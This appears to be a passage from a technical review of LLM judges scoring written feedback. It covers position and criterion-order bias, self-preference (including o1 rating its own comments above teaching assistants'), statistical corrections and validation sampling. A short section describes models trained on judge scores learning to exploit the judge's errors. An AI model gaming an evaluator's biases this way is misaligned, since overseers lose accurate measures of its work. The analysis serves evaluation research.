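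$$\frac{0.02 + 0.16 + 1.35 + 1.40 + 2 \times 0.50}{1.10} \approx 3.57$$

If the rubric runs from 5 to 1, the extra weight goes to the 1 and the hint's score is 3.38. The giveaway's score falls by the same amount, from 3.14 to 2.95, so the hint still scores higher. But a rule that accepts comments scoring above 3.5 would reject the hint with this rubric and accept it with the other.

Changing the prompt's wording did little to reduce the position effect. Writing the rubric as prose instead of a list made the effect 21% stronger, and telling the judge to ignore the order weakened it by only 1%. Giving worked examples for both ends of the scale weakened it by about a third. Yes-or-no verdicts were also biased. Gemma 3 27B picked its favored position about 59% of the time, where an unbiased judge would pick it 50% of the time. Scales with three or five levels generally produced less bias than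 those with two or nine.

A judge's scores may depend on the numbers in the scale as well as on their positions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests this by reversing which end of the scale means "good", converting the scores back and checking whether they differ from the original scores by more than repeated runs of the same prompt differ from each other.

### The order of the criteria

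When a prompt asks for several ratings at once, the order of the criteria may also bias the scores. The original G-Eval avoids this by scoring one criterion per prompt, but many judges of feedback don't. For example, the judges in Qian and colleagues' study returned all 16 labels together.

Xu and colleagues moved each criterion through every position in the list, using the summaries and a set of short stories. Position had a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The largest shift in an average score was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, for Qwen3.5 9B on the summaries. The same model's scores for how engaging the stories were averaged 0.52 points above its own average when that criterion came first, and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. Two teams using identical definitions could get different scores because they listed the criteria in a different order.

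### What permutation achieves

Averaging scores over balanced orders cancels a judge's preference for particular positions, but it doesn't always make the scores more accurate. Compared with ten runs of a single order, it significantly raised the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and data set, by up to 0.083. The correlation usually rose most for the judges with the strongest position bias.

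Ten random orders worked about as well as ten balanced ones. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement and five gave 87%, so most users don't need all ten. Repeating one order ten times gave only 8%, partly because the judges ran at temperature 0 and gave nearly the same answer every time. At higher temperatures, Qwen3.5 9B's correlation with human ratings of stories rose from 0.22 to 0.31, but its position bias did not fall. Some of the benefit of changing the order may therefore come from averaging varied answers, which G-Eval already does.

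On 15% to 41% of prompts, permutation also changed which of four candidate texts scored highest. This probably overstates the effect of position bias, because the figure was still 21% to 38% for GPT-OSS 120B, which had almost no position bias. The top text likely also changes because averaging over different orders breaks ties between whole-number scores.

### Random order and judging both orders

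In pairwise comparison, randomizing which comment comes first keeps position bias from favoring one writer across a large sample, and it requires no extra calls to the judge. Suppose GPT-4o-mini compares two writers, its verdicts flip with the order of the comments as they did with the summaries-first prompt, and one writer wins two thirds of the pairs on which the verdict is consistent. That writer would win 46% of all comparisons if their comments always came first and 72% if they always came second. Random order would give about 59%. It would still leave many individual verdicts wrong, and it pulls the win rate toward 50%.

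Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls but shows which verdicts depend on position. If the verdict changes with the order, a user can count the pair as a tie or discard it. *Rehearse* (2026) counts a verdict only when it is the same in both orders, which reduced the spread between repeated runs from 5.1 to 1.7 percentage points but left some pairs without a verdict.

Averaging a judge's results over both orders makes them more stable, but not necessarily more accurate. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared using one order with averaging both on 1,850 pairs, using 18 judges, and describes averaging as "a robustness step rather than a source of accuracy". If a judge changes its verdict when the order is swapped, averaging shows that the verdict is unreliable, but not which comment is better.

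*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tries to avoid the second call by predicting flips from the model's internal activity during the first one. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't provide for most of the strongest judges.

### An "equal" option with reflection

A forced choice hides ties, so if a judge picks each comment half the time, the two may be equally good, or each may be clearly better on half of the assignments. Allowing "equal" as an answer can make the judge less consistent. When Zarei and colleagues added it to their simple prompt, total disagreement between the two orders (flips plus ties in only one order) rose in six of eight settings. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, flips fell from 27% to 13% of pairs, but another 26% were ties in only one order.

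The researchers got better results by combining the option with reflection. The judge first wrote an analysis of each summary on its own, without naming a winner. It then used both analyses to compare the summaries on four criteria, in both orders. This takes four calls per pair instead of two.

Total disagreement was 44% to 65% lower than with forced choices on the same criteria without reflection. In the results with the article first, that baseline was usually worse than asking which summary was better overall.

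| Judge | Disagreement, simple forced choice | Disagreement, forced choice by criterion | Disagreement, "equal" and reflection | Consistent winner, "equal" and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 53.2% | 40.3% | 18.1% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.0% | 73.8% | 36.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 40.3% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.2% | 32.8% | 11.4% | 25.0% |

In this layout, the combined method made GPT-4o-mini less consistent than the simple forced choice did. It made the other judges clearly more consistent, but mostly because they called so many ties. Across all eight settings, they called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both on only 9% to 29%.

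That may be right for nearly identical summaries, but checking it would require human ratings. Even when GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders, it picked the same slot both times in 42% to 51% of cases, about as often as random choice would. A method that rarely names a winner also needs many more comments to find a difference between two feedback prompts.

### Estimating the order effect

A statistical model can correct for position without judging every pair twice. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give each writer *i* a quality score $s_i$ and each judge an order effect *b*. The log-odds that writer *i* beats writer *j* are

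$$s_i - s_j + b \;\text{ if } i \text{ comes first,} \qquad s_i - s_j - b \;\text{ if } j \text{ comes first}$$

Suppose a writer wins 80% of comparisons when its comments come first and 40% when they come second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. Half their sum gives a quality difference of 0.49, and half their difference gives an order effect of 0.90. Without the order effect, the writer would win about 62% of the time.

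The model can even work when each pair appears in only one order. If A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A, the quality differences around the loop cancel:

$$(s_A - s_B + b) + (s_B - s_C + b) + (s_C - s_A + b) = 3b$$

In September 2026, Cai and colleagues tested DIAL with 21 judges, which made more than 410,000 judgments of chatbot answers. In one test, they took five judges with strong position effects, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept all the judgments made with the answers in one order but only 5% of those made in the other. DIAL's predictions of human preferences stayed stable on all three data sets, while a pooled model's predictions, which ignored order, became much worse.

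DIAL assumes that a judge's order effect is the same for every pair, which is doubtful if position matters more when two texts are close in quality. In simulations where the effect varied between pairs, DIAL's error roughly doubled but remained smaller than the error from using the limited human comparisons alone. DIAL also leaves out ties, which made up about 7% to 11% of the judgments. Like Daynauth and colleagues' method, it rates writers rather than individual comments.

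### Consistent verdicts can still be wrong

If a judge prefers the warm but false comment to the hint in both orders, its flip rate on that pair is zero. The LLMBar results suggest that weak judges often make this kind of error. Qwen3 1.7B was right 46.3% of the time and flipped on 32% of pairs. When it flips, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the flipped pairs contribute 16 points to its accuracy. If its accuracy was similar in both orders, it was right both times on about 30% of pairs and wrong both times on about 38%. Removing the flipped pairs would therefore leave more wrong verdicts than right ones.

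Judges can still disagree with each other after correcting for order. When Zarei and colleagues combined each judge's verdicts from both orders, kappa between pairs of judges was only 0.29 to 0.52.

With known correct answers, a tester can measure consistency and accuracy together. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) counts a judge as correct on a pair only if it picks the better answer in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer gets 0% under this rule, but would get 50% under ordinary scoring if the better answer came first half the time. A judge that always prefers the worse answer also gets 0%, although a swap test without labels would rate it as perfectly consistent. Swapping also can't reveal a judge's preference for its own writing, because the judge picks the same text in either position.

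## Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than its quality warrants. Studies of feedback are prone to it because they often use the same model to write the comments and score them. Chen and colleagues report that in Koutcheme and colleagues' study, GPT-4 rated 99% of its own feedback as meeting all three criteria, compared with about 70% of GPT-3.5's. Scarlatos and colleagues (2024) also got nearly perfect scores when GPT-4 judged its own feedback on mathematics questions, and they suspected that the scores were inflated. GPT-4 probably did write better feedback than GPT-3.5, so neither result shows how much of its score came from self-preference.

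### What a high score for its own text can mean

A judge can score its own comments above a teacher's for several reasons. The comments may be better. The judge may be lenient with everyone, or it may favor machine-written style, whichever model wrote the text. It may also favor models from its own family, such as other versions of Gemini (family preference). The conclusion that a judge favors its own text in particular rests on five premises.

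| Premise | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The judge's comments are worse than its scores suggest | Human labels or objective tests for the same comments |
| It doesn't overrate everyone as much | Its errors on other writers' comments |
| It doesn't overrate unrelated models as much | Comments by several models as well as by people |
| It doesn't overrate its relatives as much | Comments by models from its own family |
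| Length and formatting don't explain the difference | Comments matched or edited for these features |

Self-preference and a general bias toward machine-written text distort a comparison between a model's feedback and teachers' feedback equally, so someone making that comparison may not care which bias the judge has. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because replacing the judge with another model removes self-preference but may leave the bias toward machine-written text.

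### Nine teaching assistants and o1

The most informative test on feedback is Chen and colleagues' study, which was published in August 2026 and used comments from late 2024. The study had 15 questions with six student answers each. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 commented on all 90 answers, and nine teaching assistants commented on 30 each, so every answer had three human comments and one from o1. Three researchers scored the 360 comments without knowing who wrote them, and the median of their scores was the human rating. Then o1 scored the same comments with the same rubric.

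The rubric gives 0 to 2 points on each of five criteria. The last three columns apply it to the invented comments.

| Criterion | 2 points | 0 points | Giveaway | Hint | Warm comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Credits an important correct element | Praises something wrong, or misses what is right | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Identification | States a critical flaw clearly | Misses the flaw, or calls a correct part wrong | 2 | 1 | 0 |
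| Guidance | Specific advice that is likely to help | No advice, or advice that makes the answer worse | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Concealment | Reveals nothing new about the answer | Gives the full answer, or a wrong one | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Conversationality | Clear, brief and addressed to the student | Confusing, too long or not addressed to the student | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **8** | **9** | **2** |

The rubric has no criterion for accuracy, but the warm comment loses points on four criteria because of its false advice. The giveaway shows a weakness of the total. In the researchers' experience, a total of 8 or more was generally acceptable, but a 0 on any criterion made a comment unacceptable. The giveaway has a total of at least 8 and also a 0.

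The researchers agreed with each other more than with o1. The table shows quadratic weighted kappas, averaged over the three pairs of researchers and over the three pairs of one researcher and o1.

| Criterion | Between people | Between o1 and people |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Identification | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Guidance | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Concealment | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Conversationality | 0.32 | 0.28 |
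| Total score | 0.56 | 0.34 |

For the total score, the individual kappas ranged from 0.55 to 0.58 between two people and from 0.31 to 0.41 between a person and o1. Part of this gap may come from practice, since the researchers had discussed their disagreements over three rounds of 20 comments, while o1 had only the written rubric.

People also rated o1's comments higher than the assistants', with an average of 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.91, and only two of the nine assistants scored higher than o1. An unbiased judge would therefore have put o1 ahead by about 0.6 points. The gap in o1's ratings was larger because it scored its own comments above the human ratings and the assistants' comments below them. Both differences were statistically significant.

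### Why leniency can't explain the result

The difference between o1's average score and the human rating can be split into general leniency *L*, a liking for machine text *M* and self-preference *S*:

$$\text{assistants' comments: } L \qquad \text{o1's comments: } L + M + S$$

The difference was negative for the assistants, so *L* is below zero, meaning o1 was strict. It was positive for o1's own comments, so *M* and *S* together outweighed the strictness. Leniency or strictness alone would have moved both averages in the same direction.

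It is unlikely that o1 produced this pattern just by exaggerating differences between comments. Exaggeration could have the same effect without any self-preference. For example, if o1 had doubled every comment's distance from 8.2, the average for its own comments would have risen from 8.50 to 8.80, and the assistants' average would have fallen from 7.91 to 7.62. But exaggeration would also have widened the gaps between individual assistants. People gave one assistant an average of 9.63 and another 7.03, yet in o1's ratings the two beat o1's own comments about equally often.

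A preference for length could also explain this, because o1's comments averaged 61 words and the assistants' 35. But the assistant with the 9.63 average wrote 65 words per comment and the other wrote 22, so a judge that simply favored longer comments should have scored those two differently as well.

The study can't separate *M* from *S*, because o1 was the only model that wrote comments and the only one that judged them all. Adding comments by an unrelated model would help separate them, since o1's scores for those comments would differ from the human ratings by *L* + *M*. If o1 scored them 0.4 points above the human ratings and its own comments 0.5 points above, self-preference would account for 0.1 points. Chen and colleagues call their result self-preference, but they also suggest that familiarity may be the better explanation. If so, a judge from another company could have a similar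 bias.

### Machine feedback against human feedback

*MAGIC* (Jordan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested a judge on feedback it had not written. Google's Gemma 3 12B wrote feedback on practice essays for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and OpenAI's o4-mini compared it with the test makers' published commentaries. For 12 pairs, two people also chose the better feedback on five criteria, and a third settled their disagreements.

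| Question | Kappa between people | Kappa between judge and settled labels |
|---|---|---|
| More relevant to the essay? | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Better at showing weaknesses? | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Better at showing strengths? | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| More specific and actionable? | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| More helpful overall? | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | **0.578** | **0.139** |

The two kappas are 0 because o4-mini chose Gemma's feedback every time on both criteria across the full set of essays, and a judge that always gives the same verdict has a kappa of 0 however often it is right. With 12 pairs, none of the kappas is precise.

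Jordan and colleagues conclude that LLMs prefer LLM-written feedback. Their results don't support this as a general rule, because o4-mini mostly preferred the human commentaries to feedback by Llama 3.3 70B. Without the paper's multi-agent method, Llama's feedback won only 4% of comparisons on relevance and 42% on overall helpfulness. The human commentaries were also written to explain a score, so feedback written to help the student may actually be more actionable. The test does show that a judge can prefer LLM-written feedback far more often than people do, even when the feedback comes from another company's model.

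In the original G-Eval paper, Liu and colleagues also examined whether judges favor machine text. They took pairs of news summaries, one by a freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5, and grouped them by whether people had preferred the human summary, preferred GPT-3.5's or rated the two equal. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries the higher average score in all three groups, though the averages all lay between 3.75 and 4 out of 5.

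This is weaker evidence than it seems. The people comparing the summaries barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07). If their preferences were mostly noise, so was the split into groups, and we would expect the same result in all three. GPT-4 still rated GPT-3.5's summaries slightly higher on average, which could reflect real quality, a preference for models from the same family, or a preference for machine-written text. It can't be self-preference in the strict sense, since GPT-4 wrote none of the summaries.

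### Proposed causes

One proposed cause of self-preference is that judges recognize their own writing. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Panickssery and colleagues (2024) that models better at recognizing their own text also favored it more. This correlation doesn't show that recognition causes the preference.

In August 2026, Chae and colleagues directly tested how believed authorship affects scores, using ten models including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model picked 20 story ideas from a list of 200, and all ten then rated the selections from 1 to 7. Selections averaged about 4.9 when the prompt called them "your own selection" and about 4.5 when it attributed them to another language model. The scores were nearly the same whether the label was true or false. All ten judges gave higher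 scores under the "own" label than under the "other" label. On average, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them compared with scores given without labels.

Prompts for scoring feedback should therefore not mention who wrote it. A judge that scores a comment in the same conversation where it wrote it may get the same cue without any label. Labels that name other authors also affect judges' preferences. Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), whom Chae and colleagues cite, found that judges most preferred text labelled as an expert's, then a human's, then a language model's.

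Wataoka and colleagues (2024) propose instead that judges like text they find predictable. The usual measure is perplexity, calculated from the probabilities that the judge assigns to the text's *n* tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_t}$$

A judge may favor its own text because that text tends to have low perplexity under the same model, which chose tokens to which it assigned high probability. If so, the judge doesn't need to recognize the text as its own, and it should also favor text from similar models.

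In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) measured how predictable judges from four older families of open models found text from their own family and from others. Text from the judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, and text from other families −1.38, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4. Controlling for this difference in a regression reduced the estimated family preference by 61%, though the researchers don't claim that predictability causes the preference.

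Experiments with style also support this explanation. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in the same "attractive" style. Self-preference then fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version.

Liu and colleagues suggest a third cause, that a model may use the same idea of quality when writing and judging. Some details of the o1 study fit this explanation. The prompt for writing comments contained guidelines that matched the rubric, so if o1 had its own idea of what acknowledging a student's understanding involves, it would write comments that fit this idea and give lower scores to assistants who read the guideline differently. In the study, o1 did underrate the assistants on acknowledgment and overrate itself. Hiding the author's identity or rewriting the text wouldn't correct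 a bias with this cause.

Shared mistakes can also raise the scores a model gives its own feedback. A model that misreads a student's program may write a false comment and then, as the judge, approve it because it misreads the program again.

### Comparing judges on the same text

Measuring family preference by whether a judge picks its relatives more often than other models confuses preference with quality, because the relatives' answers may be better. In a September 2026 study by Awuni and colleagues, four judges compared answers by models from the same four families, though no judge scored its own text. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers a win rate 16 points higher than the other families' average, while the Yi judge gave Yi's answers a rate 0.4 points lower. Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so these gaps alone don't show that the Qwen judge was very biased or that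 the Yi judge was fair.

Keeping the writer fixed and changing the judge avoids the problem. The table shows each family's win rate. A verdict that changes when the order of the two outputs is swapped counts as half a win.

| Writer's family | Judge from the same family | Other three judges | Family preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
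| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

The other three judges rated Yi's answers as weak, while the Yi judge rated them as about average. Accounting for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs didn't reduce the estimated preference. The true effect may be larger than the table shows, because 55% of verdicts flipped when the answer order was reversed, and counting these as half a win hides any family preference on those pairs.

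The method compares the four judges with one another, so it would miss any bias they all shared, such as a preference for machine-generated text.

### Comparing judges with a standard of quality

*Beyond the Surface* compares the judge's verdicts with those of a reference panel of three other models. If $\delta$ is the true difference in quality between a judge's answer and a rival's, and $b$ is the judge's bias, self-preference is the resulting change in the judge's own win rate:

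$$\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Qwen 2.5 72B's answers beat Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of comparisons when Qwen was the judge, 50.0% when Llama was the judge, and 54.5% when the reference panel judged. Qwen therefore rated its own answers slightly lower than the panel did, so the gap between the two judges does not show self-preference. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with people on only 74% of 100 pairs from another comparison.

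By the same formula, a bias of 0.4 adds 9.9 percentage points to the win rate if the two answers are equally good, but only 3.6 if their quality differs by 2. Self-preference is therefore most likely to change the outcome when two writers are close in quality, which is also when people most need a careful judge.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied only pairs of answers that two reference judges had scored nearly equally. They measured self-preference as how often a model chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose a designated answer from a pair by two other models. Of 20 models, eight favored themselves, nine favored others and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat favored itself most (it chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored other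 models most (19% against 42%).

The baseline does not fully remove general preferences for length or style, although the researchers say it does. Their formula counts each pair of answers by other models twice, once with each answer as the designated one. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs with a consistent verdict, regardless of what the judge prefers. A judge that prefers long answers would seem to favor itself if it writes long ones and to disfavor itself if it writes short ones.

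*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found that self-ratings vary widely between models. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rated its own answers 38% lower than other judges did, while GLM-4-Flash rated its own 90% higher.

### Criteria with objectively correct verdicts

A program can check some criteria, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used such criteria in April 2026 to find each judge's errors. They counted how often the judge marked a failed criterion as satisfied, which is 1 minus the true negative rate, and compared the rates for different writers:

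$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

A judge that is equally lenient with every model has a ratio of 1. The table shows the ratios for instructions such as "no commas" (IFEval), code tests (LiveCodeBench) and criteria for medical conversations (HealthBench). No program can check the medical criteria, so the standard there was a majority vote of five judges.

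| Judge | Instructions | Code | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

The ratios are a poor way to rank judges by how biased they are, because a judge's highest possible ratio depends on how often it passes other models' failures. A lenient judge that passes 75% of them can't have a ratio above 1.33, even if it passes all of its own failures. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20 for code, so it must have passed at most 5% of other models' failures. It was also the most accurate judge, with correct verdicts on 97% of the tests.

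Shared mistakes probably explain part of the result for code. GPT-5's own failures are on problems it couldn't solve, while weaker models also fail on problems that GPT-5 can easily check. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains when they account for difficulty, though the formula used for the table doesn't account for it.

The medical results are more relevant to scoring feedback. Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy, and it changed models' overall scores by up to 10 points. In the test with instructions, judging one criterion at a time produced much less self-preference than pairwise comparisons, but about as much as giving the whole text a single score.

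### Two tests that found no self-preference

Seven of the ten models in Chae and colleagues' study scored their own selections of story ideas higher even without labels. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points out of 7, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. When the researchers adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06). With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points.

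This result gives little evidence about written feedback. The selections consisted of sentences someone else had written, so the judges couldn't favor their own wording. The researchers chose this material to remove the effect of style, which may be one of the main causes of self-preference.

The news summaries in Zarei and colleagues' study contained the models' own wording. GPT-OSS 120B was the only model that both wrote and judged them. With the article first and a forced choice, its summaries won 55.1% of comparisons when it was the judge and 55.3% when the other three models judged. In the other three set-ups, the difference was between −1.5 and +0.1 points, and none of the four differences was significant. By comparison, GPT-4o-mini rated Qwen's summaries 13 to 16 points above the other judges' average.

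The result rules out a large self-preference for this model in this setting, but not a small one. With 1,200 verdicts from GPT-OSS and 3,600 from the others, the 95% margin of error is at least 3 points, about the size of the smallest family preference in the table above. Two of the other three judges also came from OpenAI. If they favored GPT-OSS because it is a related model, the comparison would understate its self-preference.

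### Using a judge from another family

Choosing a judge from a different family than the model that writes the feedback removes self-preference in the strict sense and should reduce family preference. This is an easy precaution when only one model does the writing. But o4-mini's verdicts on Gemma's feedback show that such a judge can still disagree badly with people. Models from different companies may also be related in less visible ways, because some are trained on similar data or on each other's output.

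If the best available judge is also the writer, avoiding self-preference means using a weaker judge. Chen and colleagues tried several models as writer and as judge on small samples, and o1 performed best in both roles. A less biased judge that misses more errors may be worse overall, so the choice between judges should be based on how well each agrees with human labels.

A single judge from one of the model families being compared may favor that family's feedback. A panel with one judge from each family spreads this advantage across the families. With Awuni and colleagues' four judges, changing the make-up of the panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced one. In Pombal and colleagues' test, a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

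Self-preference matters less when the same model writes all the feedback and the question is which prompt works better. A fixed bonus for the judge's own text raises both prompts' average scores equally, so it cancels out. The bonus doesn't cancel if one prompt produces text that is more typical of the model.

### When the scores become training rewards

Developers can also use a judge's scores to train the model that writes the feedback. Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor based on Llama 3.1 8B partly on scores from GPT-4o, although those scores correlated at only 0.27 with human ratings. A model trained this way also learns the judge's errors. Liu and colleagues (2023) warned that a model rewarded by LLM judges could learn the judges' criteria instead of the real ones, but didn't test this.

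To see how large the effect could be, suppose a program picks the highest-scoring of eight comments to train on, and the scores depend equally on real quality and on a judge preference unrelated to quality. On average, the chosen comment is 1.0 standard deviations better than a typical one, and it also fits the judge's preference 1.0 standard deviations better. The score adds the two, so it shows twice the real improvement. If the score measured only quality, the chosen comment would be 1.4 standard deviations better.

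If all eight comments came from the same model, a fixed bonus for the judge's own text would do no harm here, because it wouldn't change which comment wins. Bias does harm when it raises some comments' scores more than others. If the judge gives predictable text higher scores, training favors the most predictable comments. If it misreads the function in the invented example as counting all the numbers, training favors the warm comment and others like it.

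The judge that supplied the rewards can't detect this, because it would score the trained model's comments highly for the same reasons it rewarded them during training. A judge from another family might detect a change in style, but it could make the same mistake. Human labels on comments from before and after training would show whether the feedback had improved.

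## Checking a judge with a small validation sample

Most of the problems described so far can be seen only when people label some of the comments the judge has scored. A validation sample is a small set of these labelled comments, typically 50 to a few hundred. It can help show whether the judge is usable for a given criterion, where it goes wrong and whether it treats feedback from some sources differently.

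### What a small sample can answer

Whether a judge is usable depends on the criterion. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and an LLM ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria.

To find out where the judge fails, someone has to read the comments where its scores differ from human scores. If a type of mistake affects 5% of comments, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one example. If it affects 1%, the chance is about 40%, so a small sample will often miss rare failures.

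Comparing the judge's agreement across sources takes many more labels. Suppose the judge agrees with a teacher on 80% of one model's comments and 90% of another's. With 50 comments from each model, the 95% margin of error on this gap is about 14 points, which is larger than the gap. Detecting the gap with 80% probability would take about 200 comments from each model. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses GPT-5.4 as its judge, had only about four human-rated items for each combination of model and test situation, too few to estimate a kappa for each model.

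### Drawing and labelling the comments

Before the test begins, the criterion needs a final definition that both the people and the judge will use. Almousa and colleagues ran four pilot rounds with 50 teacher comments each. After each round, the two raters discussed their disagreements and clarified the definitions, and in the last round their kappa reached 0.77.

Comments used to improve a judge's prompt can't also be used to test it. Arawjo (2026) notes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that separate sets for the two steps are rare in systems with LLM judges. Suppose someone tries ten prompts on the same 50 comments, and each prompt would agree with people 80% of the time in the long run. If the prompts' errors were independent, luck alone would raise the best prompt's agreement to about 89%. Real prompts make many of the same errors, so the increase is smaller,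 but it doesn't disappear.

The test comments should be a random sample of the feedback the judge will score in practice. According to Kim, researchers often use whatever items are convenient and rarely justify how many they label. Taking one comment from each of 50 essays is better than taking five from each of ten, because comments on the same essay tend to share the same problems.

The raters shouldn't know who or what wrote a comment, or how the judge scored it. In Qian and colleagues' study, coders could look at labels from two of the judges, which may have raised the coders' agreement with those judges. The annotation tool in Potato's *Judge Calibration* prevents raters from seeing the judge's labels by storing them separately from the pages that raters use. Even when the author's name is hidden, a comment's style may still reveal who or what wrote it.

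At least two people should label part of the sample independently. Without this overlap, a user can't tell whether low agreement comes from a bad judge or a vague criterion. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 chatbot replies and a second expert labelled 100 of them, without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. On the main question, the judge's agreement with the first expert was only moderate (kappa 0.52), but the second expert's was about the same (0.54).

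This comparison is fair only if the judge's scores are checked against those of single raters. The judge in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) agreed with people better than they agreed with each other, probably because its scores were compared with the average of three people's scores.

The last step is to compare the labels separately for each criterion. For a yes-or-no criterion, every statistic used so far can be calculated from four counts (valid and passed, valid and rejected, invalid and passed, invalid and rejected). These counts also show how few invalid comments the sample contains.

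### How uncertain the results are

If *k* of *n* comments have some property and $\hat{p} = k/n$, the Wilson interval gives a 95% range for the true share:

$$\frac{k + \tfrac{1}{2}z^2 \pm z\sqrt{k(1-\hat{p}) + \tfrac{1}{4}z^2}}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The more familiar formula, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, is unreliable in small samples. If a judge catches two of eight invalid comments, the formula gives a lower limit of −5% for its catch rate.

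| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and teacher agree on 40 of 50 comments | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| They agree on 80 of 100 comments | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| Judge catches 2 of 8 invalid comments | 25% | 7% to 59% |
| Judge catches 8 of 8 invalid comments | 100% | 68% to 100% |
| Judge catches 25 of 100 invalid comments | 25% | 18% to 34% |

The rows with eight invalid comments are realistic. If 7.5% of the feedback is invalid, as for the first writer in the discussion of leniency, a random sample of 100 comments will contain about eight invalid ones. The true negative rate is calculated from those eight comments alone, however many valid ones people have labelled. Finding 100 invalid comments by random sampling would take more than 1,300 labels.

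Even so, catching two of eight invalid comments is enough to reject a judge if the task requires a true negative rate of 80%. A judge that caught all eight could still miss almost a third of invalid comments, so that result wouldn't be enough to approve it. Small tests of agreement have the same problem. With 12 pairs, as in Jordan and colleagues' comparison of essay feedback, perfect agreement would be compatible with a true agreement rate of 76%.

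Arawjo's software for analyzing evaluation results, evalstats, reports no statistics for samples smaller than 15. It applies the same cutoff to the number of human labels when it uses them to correct a judge's scores.

### Sampling by the judge's verdict

When invalid comments are rare, a user can learn more from the same number of labels by sampling passed and rejected comments separately. The table shows 1,000 comments, of which 7.5% are invalid, scored by a judge with a true positive rate of 0.96 and a true negative rate of 0.25.

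| | Rejected by the judge | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Valid comments | 37 | 888 |
| Invalid comments | 19 | 56 |
| **All comments** | **56** | **944** |
| Share invalid | 34% | 6% |

A validation sample needs both rejected and passed comments. The rejected comments are few and a third of them are invalid, but three quarters of all invalid comments are among those the judge passed. Labelling only the rejected comments shows how often a rejection is right but leaves out these missed errors. Labelling only the passed comments finds them, but doesn't show how many good comments the judge rejects.

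Suppose people label 50 comments from each group and find 17 invalid ones among the rejected and three among the passed. Taken at face value, the judge caught 17 of 20, a true negative rate of 85%. This is badly wrong, because the sample contains most of the rejected comments but only about one in 19 of the passed ones. Each labelled comment has to count for the number of comments it represents, which is 56/50 = 1.12 for a rejected one and 944/50 = 18.88 for a passed one:

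$$\text{TNR} = \frac{17 \times 1.12}{17 \times 1.12 + 3 \times 18.88} = \frac{19.0}{75.7} \approx 25\%$$

The same weights raise the true positive rate from 59% to 96%.

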